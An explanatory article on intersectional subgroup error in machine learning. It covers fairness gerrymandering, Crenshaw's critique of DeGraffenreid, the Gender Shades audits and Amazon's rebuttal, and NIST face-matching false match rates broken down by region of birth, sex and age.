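# Intersectional subgroup error in machine learning: finding, measuring and reducing it, and how to divide age into groups

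## What subgroup error is and how an average hides it

Intersectional subgroup error is the share of cases that a machine learning model gets wrong among people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as women over 65 born in East Africa. A single overall accuracy figure doesn't show this error. Even separate figures for women, men and each racial group can all look fine while the model fails badly for one combination. Researchers have known of the problem since at least 2018, when the Gender Shades audit found that commercial face-analysis software did worst on darker-skinned women. Recent bias audits still mostly ignore combinations, according to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026).

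### The basic terms

A classifier is a function that takes recorded facts about a case and returns a guess about something unknown. For example, a bank might use one to predict from an applicant's income and credit history whether the applicant will repay a loan. A classifier can also guess whether something has already happened. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of financial fraud.

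An attribute is a recorded characteristic of a person, such as sex, skin tone, region of birth or age. Everyone who shares one value of one attribute, such as all women, forms a single-attribute group, which much of the technical literature calls a "marginal" group. Everyone who shares a combination of values, such as women over 65, forms an intersectional subgroup, or "subgroup" for short.

A cell is one combination of values across all the chosen attributes. If an auditor records sex, region of birth and age group, then women over 65 born in East Africa are a cell. *MESD* (2026), a paper on measuring how stable a model's explanations are across groups, builds its groups this way, so each person belongs to exactly one. Women over 65 are a subgroup but not a cell, because they come from every region. Subgroups like this can overlap, as women over 65 and women born in East Africa do.

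The error rate is the share of a group's cases that the model gets wrong, so 30 wrong predictions about 250 women give an error rate of 12%. Errors come in two types. A false positive is a "yes" where the truth is "no", as when the bank predicts repayment and the borrower defaults. A false negative is a "no" where the truth is "yes", as when the bank turns away someone who would have repaid. The rates for the two types have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of true "no" cases that the model marks "yes", and the false negative rate is the share of true "yes" cases that it marks "no".

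The words "positive" and "negative" cause a lot of confusion. *Classification* points out that people who predict loan defaults commonly code the default as the positive outcome, which makes a rejected good borrower a false positive rather than a false negative. Anyone reading an audit needs to know what "positive" stands for before interpreting the rates.

Face matching, at least, has a stable convention for what counts as a positive. *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats a declared match as the positive. A false positive is then wrongly matching photos of two different people, and the false match rate is how often that happens. A false negative is failing to match two photos of the same person, and the false non-match rate is how often that happens. When someone uses face matching to unlock a phone,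 a false non-match is a nuisance, but a false match lets a stranger in.

### Unequal errors and unequal decisions

Many fairness studies measure how often each group receives the favourable decision, such as a loan, an interview or release on bail, rather than how often the model makes errors for each group. Two groups can receive favourable decisions at the same rate and still have very different error rates, so evidence about one measure is weak evidence about the other.

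*Classification* describes a company that selects carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from another, while hiring both at the same rate. As an invented example, suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the company hires 20 from each. In the first group, it hires 20 qualified people, so its only errors are rejecting the other 30 qualified people. In the second, it picks at random, so on average it hires 10 unqualified people and rejects 40 qualified ones. The hiring rate is 20% in both groups, but the error rate is 30% in the first and 50% in the second.

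A bank can also approve two groups at different rates without making any mistakes. If 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay a loan, a bank with perfect foresight would approve them at those rates, a gap of 20 percentage points.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) sets the two kinds of gap side by side as formulas. Write S for the group, Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision and Y = 1 for a case that truly merits one. The gap in favourable decisions, which the literature calls the statistical parity gap, is

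P(Ŷ = 1 | S) − P(Ŷ = 1 | everyone outside S).

The equal opportunity gap is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, everyone outside S).

The second formula adds only the condition Y = 1, which restricts the comparison to people who merit the favourable decision. The second gap is therefore the gap in false negative rates with the opposite sign. In the hiring example, the first formula gives zero and the second gives 20 percentage points, because the company hired 40% of the qualified applicants in one group and 20% in the other.

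People disagree about whether error rates should be equal across groups. When the true outcome is more common in one group than in another, even the best possible classifier will generally have different error rates for the two, and making the rates equal means predicting less accurately than possible for someone. *Classification* replies that a gap shows who is harmed by the mistakes, and that publishing it gives developers a reason to collect better data and build better models. That reply seems good enough for an audit, because measuring a gap doesn't commit anyone to closing it by making the better-served group worse off. A harder problem is that every error rate depends on the outcome recorded as true. If that outcome is itself the product of unfair treatment, such as a biased manager's ratings, equal error rates measured against it mean very little.

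### How the average hides it

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 people: 250 Black women, 250 Black men, 250 white women and 250 white men. It makes no errors on Black men or white women, but it gets one case in five wrong for Black women and white men.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 of 250 (0%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| White | 50 of 250 (20%) | 0 of 250 (0%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
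| Both races | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

An auditor finds an error rate of 10% for both men and women, and for both Black and white people. Every single-attribute check passes with a gap of zero, even though half the people in the test face an error rate of 20%.

A group's error rate is the average of the rates in its cells, weighted by the number of people in each, so many different sets of cell rates can produce the same group rate. Suppose a model has 10% errors in all four cells, and the rate for Black women then rises. To keep the Black total at 10%, the rate for Black men has to fall by the same amount. The rate for white men then has to rise to keep the men's total at 10%, and the rate for white women has to fall. Every step from the even model to the one in the table gives the same single-attribute error rates, so the differences are visible only in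 the cells.

The checkerboard pattern looks contrived, and when the cells are equal in size, no cell's error rate can be more than twice the group average. Unequal cells can exceed that limit. Suppose a model is tested on 2,400 people and makes 20 errors on 50 Black women, 30 on 450 Black men, 80 on 950 white women and 110 on 950 white men. The error rates for women, men, Black people and white people are again all exactly 10%, but the rate for Black women is 40%, and no other cell is above 12%. This version should worry an auditor more because it doesn't depend on a symmetrical pattern. Black women are only 2% of the people in the test, so slightly lower error rates in other cells are enough to offset their high one.

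Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, gave the problem its best-known name, "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result. In their original example, a classifier outputs "yes" for Black men and white women and for nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally large groups, each sex and each race gets a "yes" half the time. They then extend the example from decisions to errors by supposing that the right answer is "yes" for a random half of each group.

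With that extension, the total error rate is 50% in all four cells. However, the false positive rate is 100% for Black men and white women and zero for Black women and white men, and the false negative rate is the reverse. An audit that reports only total error per cell would miss these differences.

The classifier in that example is a toy, but Kearns and colleagues found similar, unintended violations in subgroups when they trained models with standard methods on real datasets. They also limit which subgroups count. Any imperfect classifier has an error rate of 100% among the people it got wrong, so someone who has seen the errors can always find a group with terrible results. An auditor must therefore be able to describe a subgroup from people's attributes without first looking at who was misclassified.

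Single-attribute error rates are still useful when the cells are checked too. If every cell had the same error rate, every larger group would have it too. But some cells are too small to judge, and *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) shows that a model can then pass on the subgroups with enough data and still treat a whole single-attribute group unfairly. The paper therefore monitors both levels. It also argues that a model that treats most combinations well but "all women" badly would be hard to justify to the public.

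### How cells multiply

The number of cells is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. NIST's table of false match rates uses 2 sexes, 5 regions of birth and 5 age groups, which makes 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 cells, and lists the best and worst of them for each algorithm. Adding a yes-or-no attribute such as disability would make 100 cells, and also adding a six-step skin tone scale would make 600.

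The 50-cell table also contains overlapping subgroups. There are 12 single-attribute groups (2 + 5 + 5) and 45 subgroups that fix two attributes and leave the third open, such as women over 65 from any region. Including the 50 cells, three attributes produce 107 groups.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count the subgroups in a European case. Combining three attributes with two values each, gender with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities gives 2,592 subgroups. This count excludes age, which is also a legally protected attribute. Adding five age groups would bring it to 12,960.

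Dividing people into more cells does not add test data. If 10,000 people are spread evenly over 50 cells, each cell has 200. Over 2,592 cells, each has fewer than four, and a cell of four people can only show an error rate of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, whatever the model's real performance. Real populations are also far from evenly spread, so many cells will hold one person or nobody. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* is named after the point at which the statistical uncertainty about a group becomes larger than the disparity being measured. Every audit gets closer to that point as its categories get finer, but using coarser categories again hides subgroup errors in an average.

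### Crenshaw and DeGraffenreid

American courts faced both difficulties decades before anyone audited a classifier. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) criticised the "single-axis framework", her term for treating race and sex as separate categories of discrimination. The fairness literature takes the term "intersectionality" from her article. Her first example was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a suit by five Black women over layoffs at a car plant in St. Louis.

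The appeal ruling, the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), gives the numbers. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It employed some women in its seat and upholstery room, but none of them were Black. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 employees, in a metropolitan area where Black women were nearly 22% of the population. In January 1974 General Motors laid off about a quarter of the workforce, starting with the most recent hires. Every Black woman in production lost her job.

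The trial court would not consider Black women as a group. It allowed the plaintiffs to claim "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed partly because General Motors had been hiring women for years, though Crenshaw observes that those women were white. The court wanted to merge the race claim with another race case against the company, rather than rejecting it on the figures, and the plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. Figures for all women or for all Black employees could not show what had happened to Black women.

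On appeal, the Eighth Circuit upheld part of the outcome on other grounds but did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning. Crenshaw notes that other courts held that Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, does protect Black women.

In Crenshaw's second case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), the court made the opposite mistake. It refused to let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove discrimination in promotions from statistics on Black women alone, of whom there were very few. The court observed that promoting two Black women to supervisor would have brought their number up to the expected level, and it found that she had not made a sufficient case of discrimination. Crenshaw comments that a sample that small could not have shown discrimination whatever the employer had done.

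An error table can show that subgroup errors exist, but it covers only part of Crenshaw's argument. She was writing about how people experience discrimination and how the law responds, and *Classification* acknowledges that crossing attributes to form cells does not capture the particular disadvantages she had in mind.

### The order of an audit

An auditor first chooses the attributes and their categories, including where to divide age, and then estimates each group's error rate and its uncertainty. The auditor next searches the overlapping subgroups for the worst results and tests whether a bad combination is worse than its separate attributes would predict. It makes sense to look for causes and try a remedy only after these steps. After trying a remedy, the auditor measures everything again under the same protocol, a step that *CIFA* (2026), an audit method for face analysis, includes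 in its workflow.

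## Gender Shades and the audits that repeated it

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that labels a person male or female from one photograph of their face. This task is different from face matching, and much of the later argument about the audit was about that difference. In April and May 2017, they ran 1,270 photographs through three commercial products, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++.

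### A benchmark built from parliaments

Buolamwini and Gebru made their own test set because the existing ones had few darker-skinned women. IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, was 4.4% darker-skinned women, or about 22 people. A product could mislabel all of them and still score above 95%. Adience, a benchmark made for gender classification, was 86.2% lighter-skinned.

The new set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, consists of official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six countries rank high for the share of women in parliament, and typical skin colours in the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the human range. Politicians' portraits also come with names, titles and permissive licences.

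Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled each face, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest) and has weaknesses that matter when choosing categories. Gender Shades merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker" because a label based on a photograph can easily be off by one type. After merging, an error of one type changes a face's group only if it is between types III and IV.

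The table shows the error rate for each of the four combinations of skin type and gender, with group sizes calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (approximate) | 271 | 318 | 296 | 385 | 1,270 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
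| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

All three products did far worse on darker-skinned women than on any other group. Microsoft and IBM did best on lighter-skinned men. Face++ did best on darker-skinned men, but its results for them and for lighter-skinned men differ by about one face.

Unlike in the checkerboard example, the single-attribute figures would have revealed a disparity here. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women against 2.6% for men, and 12.9% for darker faces against 0.7% for lighter ones. But these figures don't show how unevenly the errors are spread within each group. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but 0.7% of the men and 34.5% of the women. It takes another test to tell whether the error rate for darker-skinned women is higher than the separate effects of skin type and gender would predict.

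Each of the four cells is itself an average over three skin types. Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that error rates reached 47% for women with the skin types associated with blackness, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Gender Shades did not report results by age, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers do worse on darker-skinned women of 70 than on those of 40. Its photos are of members of parliament, who include no children and few people in their early twenties.

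### What the error rate counts

The results table in *Gender Shades* labels its error rate "1 − PPV", but the numbers don't match that label. For women, positive predictive value (PPV) would be the number of women labelled female divided by the number of all faces the product labelled female, not by the number of women in the test.

The table gives ordinary error rates, meaning the share of each group's faces that got the wrong label. Microsoft's row can be used to check this. An error rate of 20.8% among 271 darker-skinned women is about 56 errors. The same calculation gives about 19 errors for darker-skinned men, 5 for lighter-skinned women and none for lighter-skinned men. The total is about 80 errors in 1,270 faces, or 6.3%, which matches the overall rate in the table.

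The true PPV can be calculated from the same counts. Among darker faces, Microsoft's product classified about 215 women (271 minus 56) and 19 men as female. It was right for 215 of those 234 faces, or 92%, so 1 − PPV would be 8%, not 20.8%. The paper's table gives 92.1% for darker-skinned women in the row labelled "true positive rate", so the PPV and true positive rate labels appear to have been swapped.

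The slip doesn't affect the main finding, but it matters to anyone who reuses the table. Microsoft's product was fairly reliable when it labeled a darker-skinned face female, and its common mistake was to label darker-skinned women male. A reader who takes the table literally would conclude that a fifth of the darker-skinned faces it labeled female belonged to men.

"Wrong" here means that the product disagreed with the annotators, who judged gender from the person's name, title and appearance. Critics object to any test that allows only two genders, and Buolamwini and Gebru themselves called the binary label reductionist. They used it because the products offered nothing else, and the companies didn't say whether it referred to sex or to gender identity. The annotators' labels are probably right nearly every time for members of parliament who go by Mr or Ms, so the objection does little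 to undermine the gap in error rates between subgroups. But the audit provides no evidence about transgender or nonbinary people.

### The South African check

A weakness of the benchmark's design is that skin type and country nearly coincide. About 570 of the 589 darker faces come from the African parliaments, and the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. The products might therefore have done worse on darker faces because the photographs were worse.

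Comparing darker and lighter faces within the South African parliament is one way to check, because it removes most of the difference between photographers. That parliament was the only African one in the set with any lighter-skinned members, its images were comparable in resolution to the European ones, and its lighting and pose were the most consistent of the six.

| South Africa only | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
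|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (approximate) | 154 | 192 | 27 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 36.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 33.1% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The pattern holds in this subset and is stronger than in the full set. All of Microsoft's errors here were on darker-skinned women. The high error rates for darker-skinned women are based on 154 people, which is plenty to show a large problem. The zero error rates for lighter-skinned women are less certain because they are based on only 27 people, and a product with a true error rate of nearly 10% could classify 27 faces without a mistake.

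Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image differences between countries do not fully explain the gap, which seems right, but the check can't rule out image quality altogether. They point out that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, so a darker-skinned person can get a worse photograph from the same camera in the same room. They also suggest that skin itself may not be the cause, since darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

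Posed portraits are also easier to label than ordinary snapshots. Gender Shades deliberately used them as an "optimistic sample" and expected higher error rates on harder images. Harder images would probably raise error rates, but they could narrow the gap between subgroups as easily as widen it, because a subgroup with no errors can only get worse.

Finally, Gender Shades covers only three products, not the whole industry, and describes them as they were in the spring of 2017. It included Microsoft and IBM for their market share, and Face++ to see whether a product developed in China would behave differently. Google had no public gender classifier to test.

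### The 2018 re-audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three products again, and added Amazon's Rekognition and a product from Kairos, a small face recognition company. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports the results.

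| | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies from the first audit had released new versions, and all three had reduced error most on darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, mostly because darker-skinned women had accounted for so many of the errors. Every product still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women was 31.4%, a gap nearly as wide as IBM's in 2017.

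*Actionable Auditing* credits public naming with prompting the improvements. That is plausible, but the study can't show it, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving just as fast without being named. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the *Gender Shades* paper, which is very quick for a new model. MIT News quoted a company representative who said the work had taken eight or nine months and "isn't specifically a response to her paper", though he added that IBM had tried to address Buolamwini's questions directly.

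The companies may also have improved more on this particular test than on darker-skinned women in general. The auditors had not given the photographs to anyone, but they had published which parliaments they used, and IBM had already built its own copy of the benchmark. A re-audit on new faces would have shown whether the improvement was specific to the test.

In its own copy of the audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the re-audit found 16.97%. The rates differ because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors took whichever label had the higher score, however low it was. A confidence score is a number that some products attach to each answer to indicate its certainty.

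Neither rule is wrong, but IBM's removes the hard cases, which are not spread evenly across groups. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence was close to 1 for lighter faces and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A strict threshold therefore discards more answers about darker-skinned women than about any other group, and turns errors into missing answers. An auditor who accepts a threshold should report how many people in each subgroup get no answer.

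The re-audit has a smaller gap of the same kind, because it left out any photograph in which the product failed to find a face. The table would therefore not show a failure like the one that led Buolamwini to begin this line of research, when face analysis software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the findings the day after they appeared. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division (AWS), called the paper misleading in a blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, and made four main objections.

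1. Labelling gender and matching faces are separate features, built with different technology and data, so errors in one say little about the other.
2. The paper did not state its confidence threshold. Amazon advised police to use 99% when matching faces.
3. The auditors had tested an outdated version, from before a significant update in November 2018.
4. Amazon had run its own test on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy.

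Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises her reply. She argued that companies should check any system that analyses faces for bias, and that the two features are related. She pointed out that a system can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and that customers often keep the default settings. For example, the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, used Rekognition and told reporters that it set no threshold. She added that customers keep using old versions, and asked how many had switched to the new one. She also said that Amazon had not published enough about the images in its test for anyone to judge it.

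Amazon was right on the first point as far as measurement goes. Nobody can convert a 31% error rate at labelling gender into a false match rate, so evidence about face matching has to come from tests of face matching. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a technology policy think tank in Washington, made a similar complaint about the news coverage, which linked the study to policing although police had no known use for gender labels. Buolamwini answered that police could use gender to narrow a search. That is possible, but it is a weaker claim than the headlines suggested.

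The other objections are weaker. Amazon's November update doesn't change how the product performed in August, when paying customers were using it. Amazon's own test is harder to assess. It was much larger than the parliamentary benchmark, with roughly 1,000 people in each of twelve cells, and would almost certainly have shown a gap of 30 points. The November version may have been far better, as Microsoft's and Megvii's new versions had been. But Amazon sorted people by ethnicity rather than skin type, and "African American" covers a wide range of skin tones, which is why *Gender Shades* had avoided such labels. Amazon also gave no error rate for any cell, so its finding of "no significant difference" can't be checked.

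Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that 26 other researchers sided with the auditors, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. They published a rebuttal and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

### What became of the products

In June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM shut down its service and left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not let police use its face recognition until a federal law regulated it. Amazon's and Microsoft's decisions were about who could buy the technology and did not address how well it labelled darker-skinned women.

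Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) describes IBM's earlier remedy, a new database of a million images meant to reflect the diversity of human faces better than its predecessors. But IBM had taken the photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had no chance to agree to their use in face recognition research.

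### Recent tests

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (January 2026) found the same failure in software that the first audits did not test. It tested three gender classifiers, InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace, on faces made by two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. InsightFace labelled Black women correctly 39.5% of the time on images from the older version and 58.5% of the time on images from the newer one. DeepFace's figures were 32.5% and 58.5%. Both classifiers were least accurate for Black women on both sets of images. FairFace was at least 95.5% accurate for women of every race.

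Generated faces have no real person behind them, so the "true" gender is whatever the researchers asked the generator to draw. If it drew an ambiguous face, the classifier could be marked wrong for the generator's mistake. But FairFace recognised nearly all of the images as women, so ambiguous images are unlikely to explain the other classifiers' errors. On the older generator's images, InsightFace and DeepFace classified most of the Black women as men, which is worse than guessing. These results don't show how common such errors are with photographs of real people, but they do show that a product's age is not a reliable guide to its accuracy. Eight years after *Gender Shades*, a developer could still pick a classifier that misclassified most Black women in a test, even though another misclassified almost none.

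Researchers now also test gender classification in general-purpose models that take both images and text. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows each model a photograph from FairFace, a set of face images labelled with seven racial groups, and asks for one word, "male" or "female". Any other reply, including a refusal or a full sentence, counts as an error, so a model that declines to guess gender looks inaccurate. The 2018 re-audit instead dropped the faces that a product failed to detect, so those failures didn't count against the product. Error rates from the two kinds of test can't be compared unless the auditors also report missing answers.

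The largest recent effort is FHIBE, a benchmark that Sony AI published in *Nature*. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people in the images agreed to this use, were paid, and can withdraw their images at any time. They reported their own pronouns rather than their gender, along with their age and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph as the *Gender Shades* annotators did.

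Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test software on eight narrow tasks, such as finding a face in an image, outlining a body and matching faces. They also tested general-purpose models on answering questions about images. The tests confirmed biases that earlier studies had found. The general-purpose models also showed strong stereotypes linked to pronouns and ancestry.

They also report that models performed worse on older people, and list this among the biases nobody had documented before. It can't be new for every task, since Buolamwini's 2019 testimony cited government tests in which face matching was less accurate for people over 71. Still, researchers can use FHIBE to examine age in ways the parliamentary benchmark did not allow, because it records each person's age in years, from 18 to 75, and sorts people into five age groups.

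The extra detail makes the cells very small. Five age groups, six pronoun categories, 20 regions of ancestry and six skin types give 3,600 possible combinations, and FHIBE has images for 1,234 of them. The median cell contains nine images, so a single error changes its error rate by 11 percentage points. Those nine images may show only two people, because people who submitted photographs of themselves sent about six each on average. *Gender Shades* used only four cells, and the smallest had more than 270 people.

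## Face matching and age estimation by region of birth, sex and age

*Gender Shades* tested software that labels a face, while NIST tests software that matches faces, on a much larger scale. Developers send their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on millions of photographs from US immigration, border and police files.

### From two photographs to a decision

Matching software uses a neural network to turn each of two photographs into a list of numbers, called a template. It compares the two templates and outputs a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. The software doesn't pick from a fixed set of answers as labelling software does, and it is usually used on people who were not in its training data.

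Raising the threshold reduces false matches (two people taken for one) but increases false non-matches (one person taken for two). NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that the score is not a probability. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others a scale from 300 to 10,000, so a threshold applies only to the algorithm it was set for.

A working system normally applies one threshold to everybody because it can't adjust to the person in the photograph, so subgroup differences in scores become differences in errors. Suppose the threshold is 70. Photographs of two different young men score 20 on average and photographs of two different elderly women score 40, with the same spread around each average. Far more of the elderly women's comparisons will reach 70 and be wrongly accepted as matches.

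Unlocking a phone requires one comparison, between the owner's stored photograph and the face in front of the camera. Checking a face against a list of banned gamblers requires a search for a match anywhere on the list. Much of the argument over NIST's results is about extending them from single comparisons to searches.

### The 2019 study

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested whether face matching had problems like those of gender classifiers. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Only the police photographs were labeled with race. For the others, they used country of birth as a proxy and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

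False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. They were higher for women than for men, though the difference was smaller than between regions. They were also higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

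Several algorithms developed in China were exceptions, with low false match rates on East Asian faces. In the American police photographs, American Indians had the highest rates, and the order of the other groups depended on sex and on the algorithm.

The study's summary mostly reports these results one attribute at a time. Together they suggest that error is highest for the oldest and youngest women from Africa and East Asia, but that is a guess until someone checks the results for each combination of region, sex and age.

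Grother and colleagues also criticise how most academic studies measure these differences. A common method is to set a separate threshold for each group, so that all groups have the same false match rate, and then compare false non-matches. Few real systems work that way, and the method hides differences in false match rates. NIST keeps the threshold fixed. For one set of charts in the study, it made just over 195 billion comparisons and used the same threshold in every cell.

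### False match rates in 50 cells

NIST's running table of 50 cells covers newer algorithms. For each cell, NIST compares high-quality portraits of two different people who share a region of birth, an age group and a sex. It sets one threshold for each algorithm so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

With the threshold set for an overall false match rate of 1 in 33,000, NIST found that an Innovatrics algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, about 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. The rate for the Nigerian women was roughly 220 times the rate for the Polish men. Grother (2026) still used this example in a June talk, *Face Recognition*, and dated the algorithm to March 2023.

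Even the Polish men's rate is about double the overall rate, which is possible because the overall rate is not an average of the cells. In the 2019 study, NIST took the threshold from a separate set of police photographs. Two people of the same sex, age and origin also tend to look more alike than two people picked at random, so the cells contain the harder comparisons.

NIST's chart for the Innovatrics algorithm also allows a comparison within one country. The rates below are rounded.

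| False match rate, Nigeria | Aged 20 to 35 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 590 |
| Women | 1 in 850 | 1 in 72 |

Among the younger adults, the women's rate is about 3 times the men's. Among people over 65, it is about 8 times the men's.

NIST condenses the 50 rates into several summary numbers. The simplest is the worst cell's rate divided by the best cell's. Another is the worst rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates, which for 50 cells is

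(FMR₁ × FMR₂ × … × FMR₅₀)^(1/50),

where FMR is the false match rate in a cell. Take three cells with rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The worst-to-best ratio is 100. The geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, so the worst rate is 10 times the geometric mean. The ordinary average would be about 1 in 270, because the worst cell dominates it, and the worst rate would then look less than 3 times as high as the average.

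In July 2022, the ratio of the worst group's rate to the geometric mean across groups ranged from just over 6 to over 300 for false matches, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. For false non-matches, it was almost always between 1 and 2. Corsight announced at the time that its false match rates were equal for Black and white test groups, among both men and women, but its false match ratio in NIST's test was 20.63. Both can be true because comparing four broad groups averages over age and many countries of origin.

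Rates for the worst cell are easier to interpret than ratios. *A Critical Choice*, a page by Paravision, which sells face recognition, reproduces these rates from NIST's table for 25 leading algorithms, chosen for their low overall false non-match rates. Eight of these algorithms are below.

| Algorithm | False non-match rate, overall | False match rate, worst cell | Worst cell as a multiple of 0.00003 |
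|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision 013 | 0.19% | 1 in 1,160 | 29 |
| Toshiba 008 | 0.17% | 1 in 230 | 146 |
| CloudWalk 007 | 0.15% | 1 in 140 | 237 |
| Clearview AI 001 | 0.19% | 1 in 120 | 282 |
| Megvii 009 | 0.18% | 1 in 69 | 480 |
| Idemia 010 | 0.17% | 1 in 69 | 483 |
| Recognito 001 | 0.13% | 1 in 53 | 626 |
| Intema 001 | 0.15% | 1 in 48 | 690 |

For 24 of the 25 algorithms, the worst cell was West African women over 65. The exception was Paravision's own algorithm, whose worst cell was Eastern European men aged 12 to 20. Paravision has an interest in publishing a list that it tops, but the figures are NIST's. The false non-match rate seems a poor guide for a buyer, because it ranges only from 0.13% to 0.19% across the 25 algorithms, while their worst-cell false match rates differ by a factor of 24. Recognito had the lowest false non-match rate but the third-highest worst-cell false match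 rate.

Grother's talk used Idemia's version 011, from 2024, and Paravision's version 020, from 2025, which are no longer the newest. But in September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences remained in NIST's latest results.

The worst-to-best ratio is undefined when the best cell has a rate of zero, as it does for Paravision's algorithm, which made no false matches in that cell. The algorithm with the lowest worst-cell rate on the list can therefore have an undefined ratio, or an enormous one if a tester replaces the zero with a tiny number. A single cell with a rate of zero also makes the geometric mean zero.

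### What photography explains

A false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person look too different for the algorithm to match them. Poor photography can cause this even if the algorithm is not at fault. Bad lighting underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. These faults make a person's new photograph less like the old one, and they affect some groups more than others.

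The 2019 study has some evidence for this. In American police photographs, which follow a standard designed to give good images of people of every race, Black and white people had the lowest false non-match rates. In photographs from border crossings, where officers work quickly and the lighting varies, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates, and the effect was stronger for older people. Black Americans and travellers from Africa are different populations, which limits the comparison. But if an algorithm simply failed on dark skin, its false non-match rate should have been high for Black people in the police photographs too.

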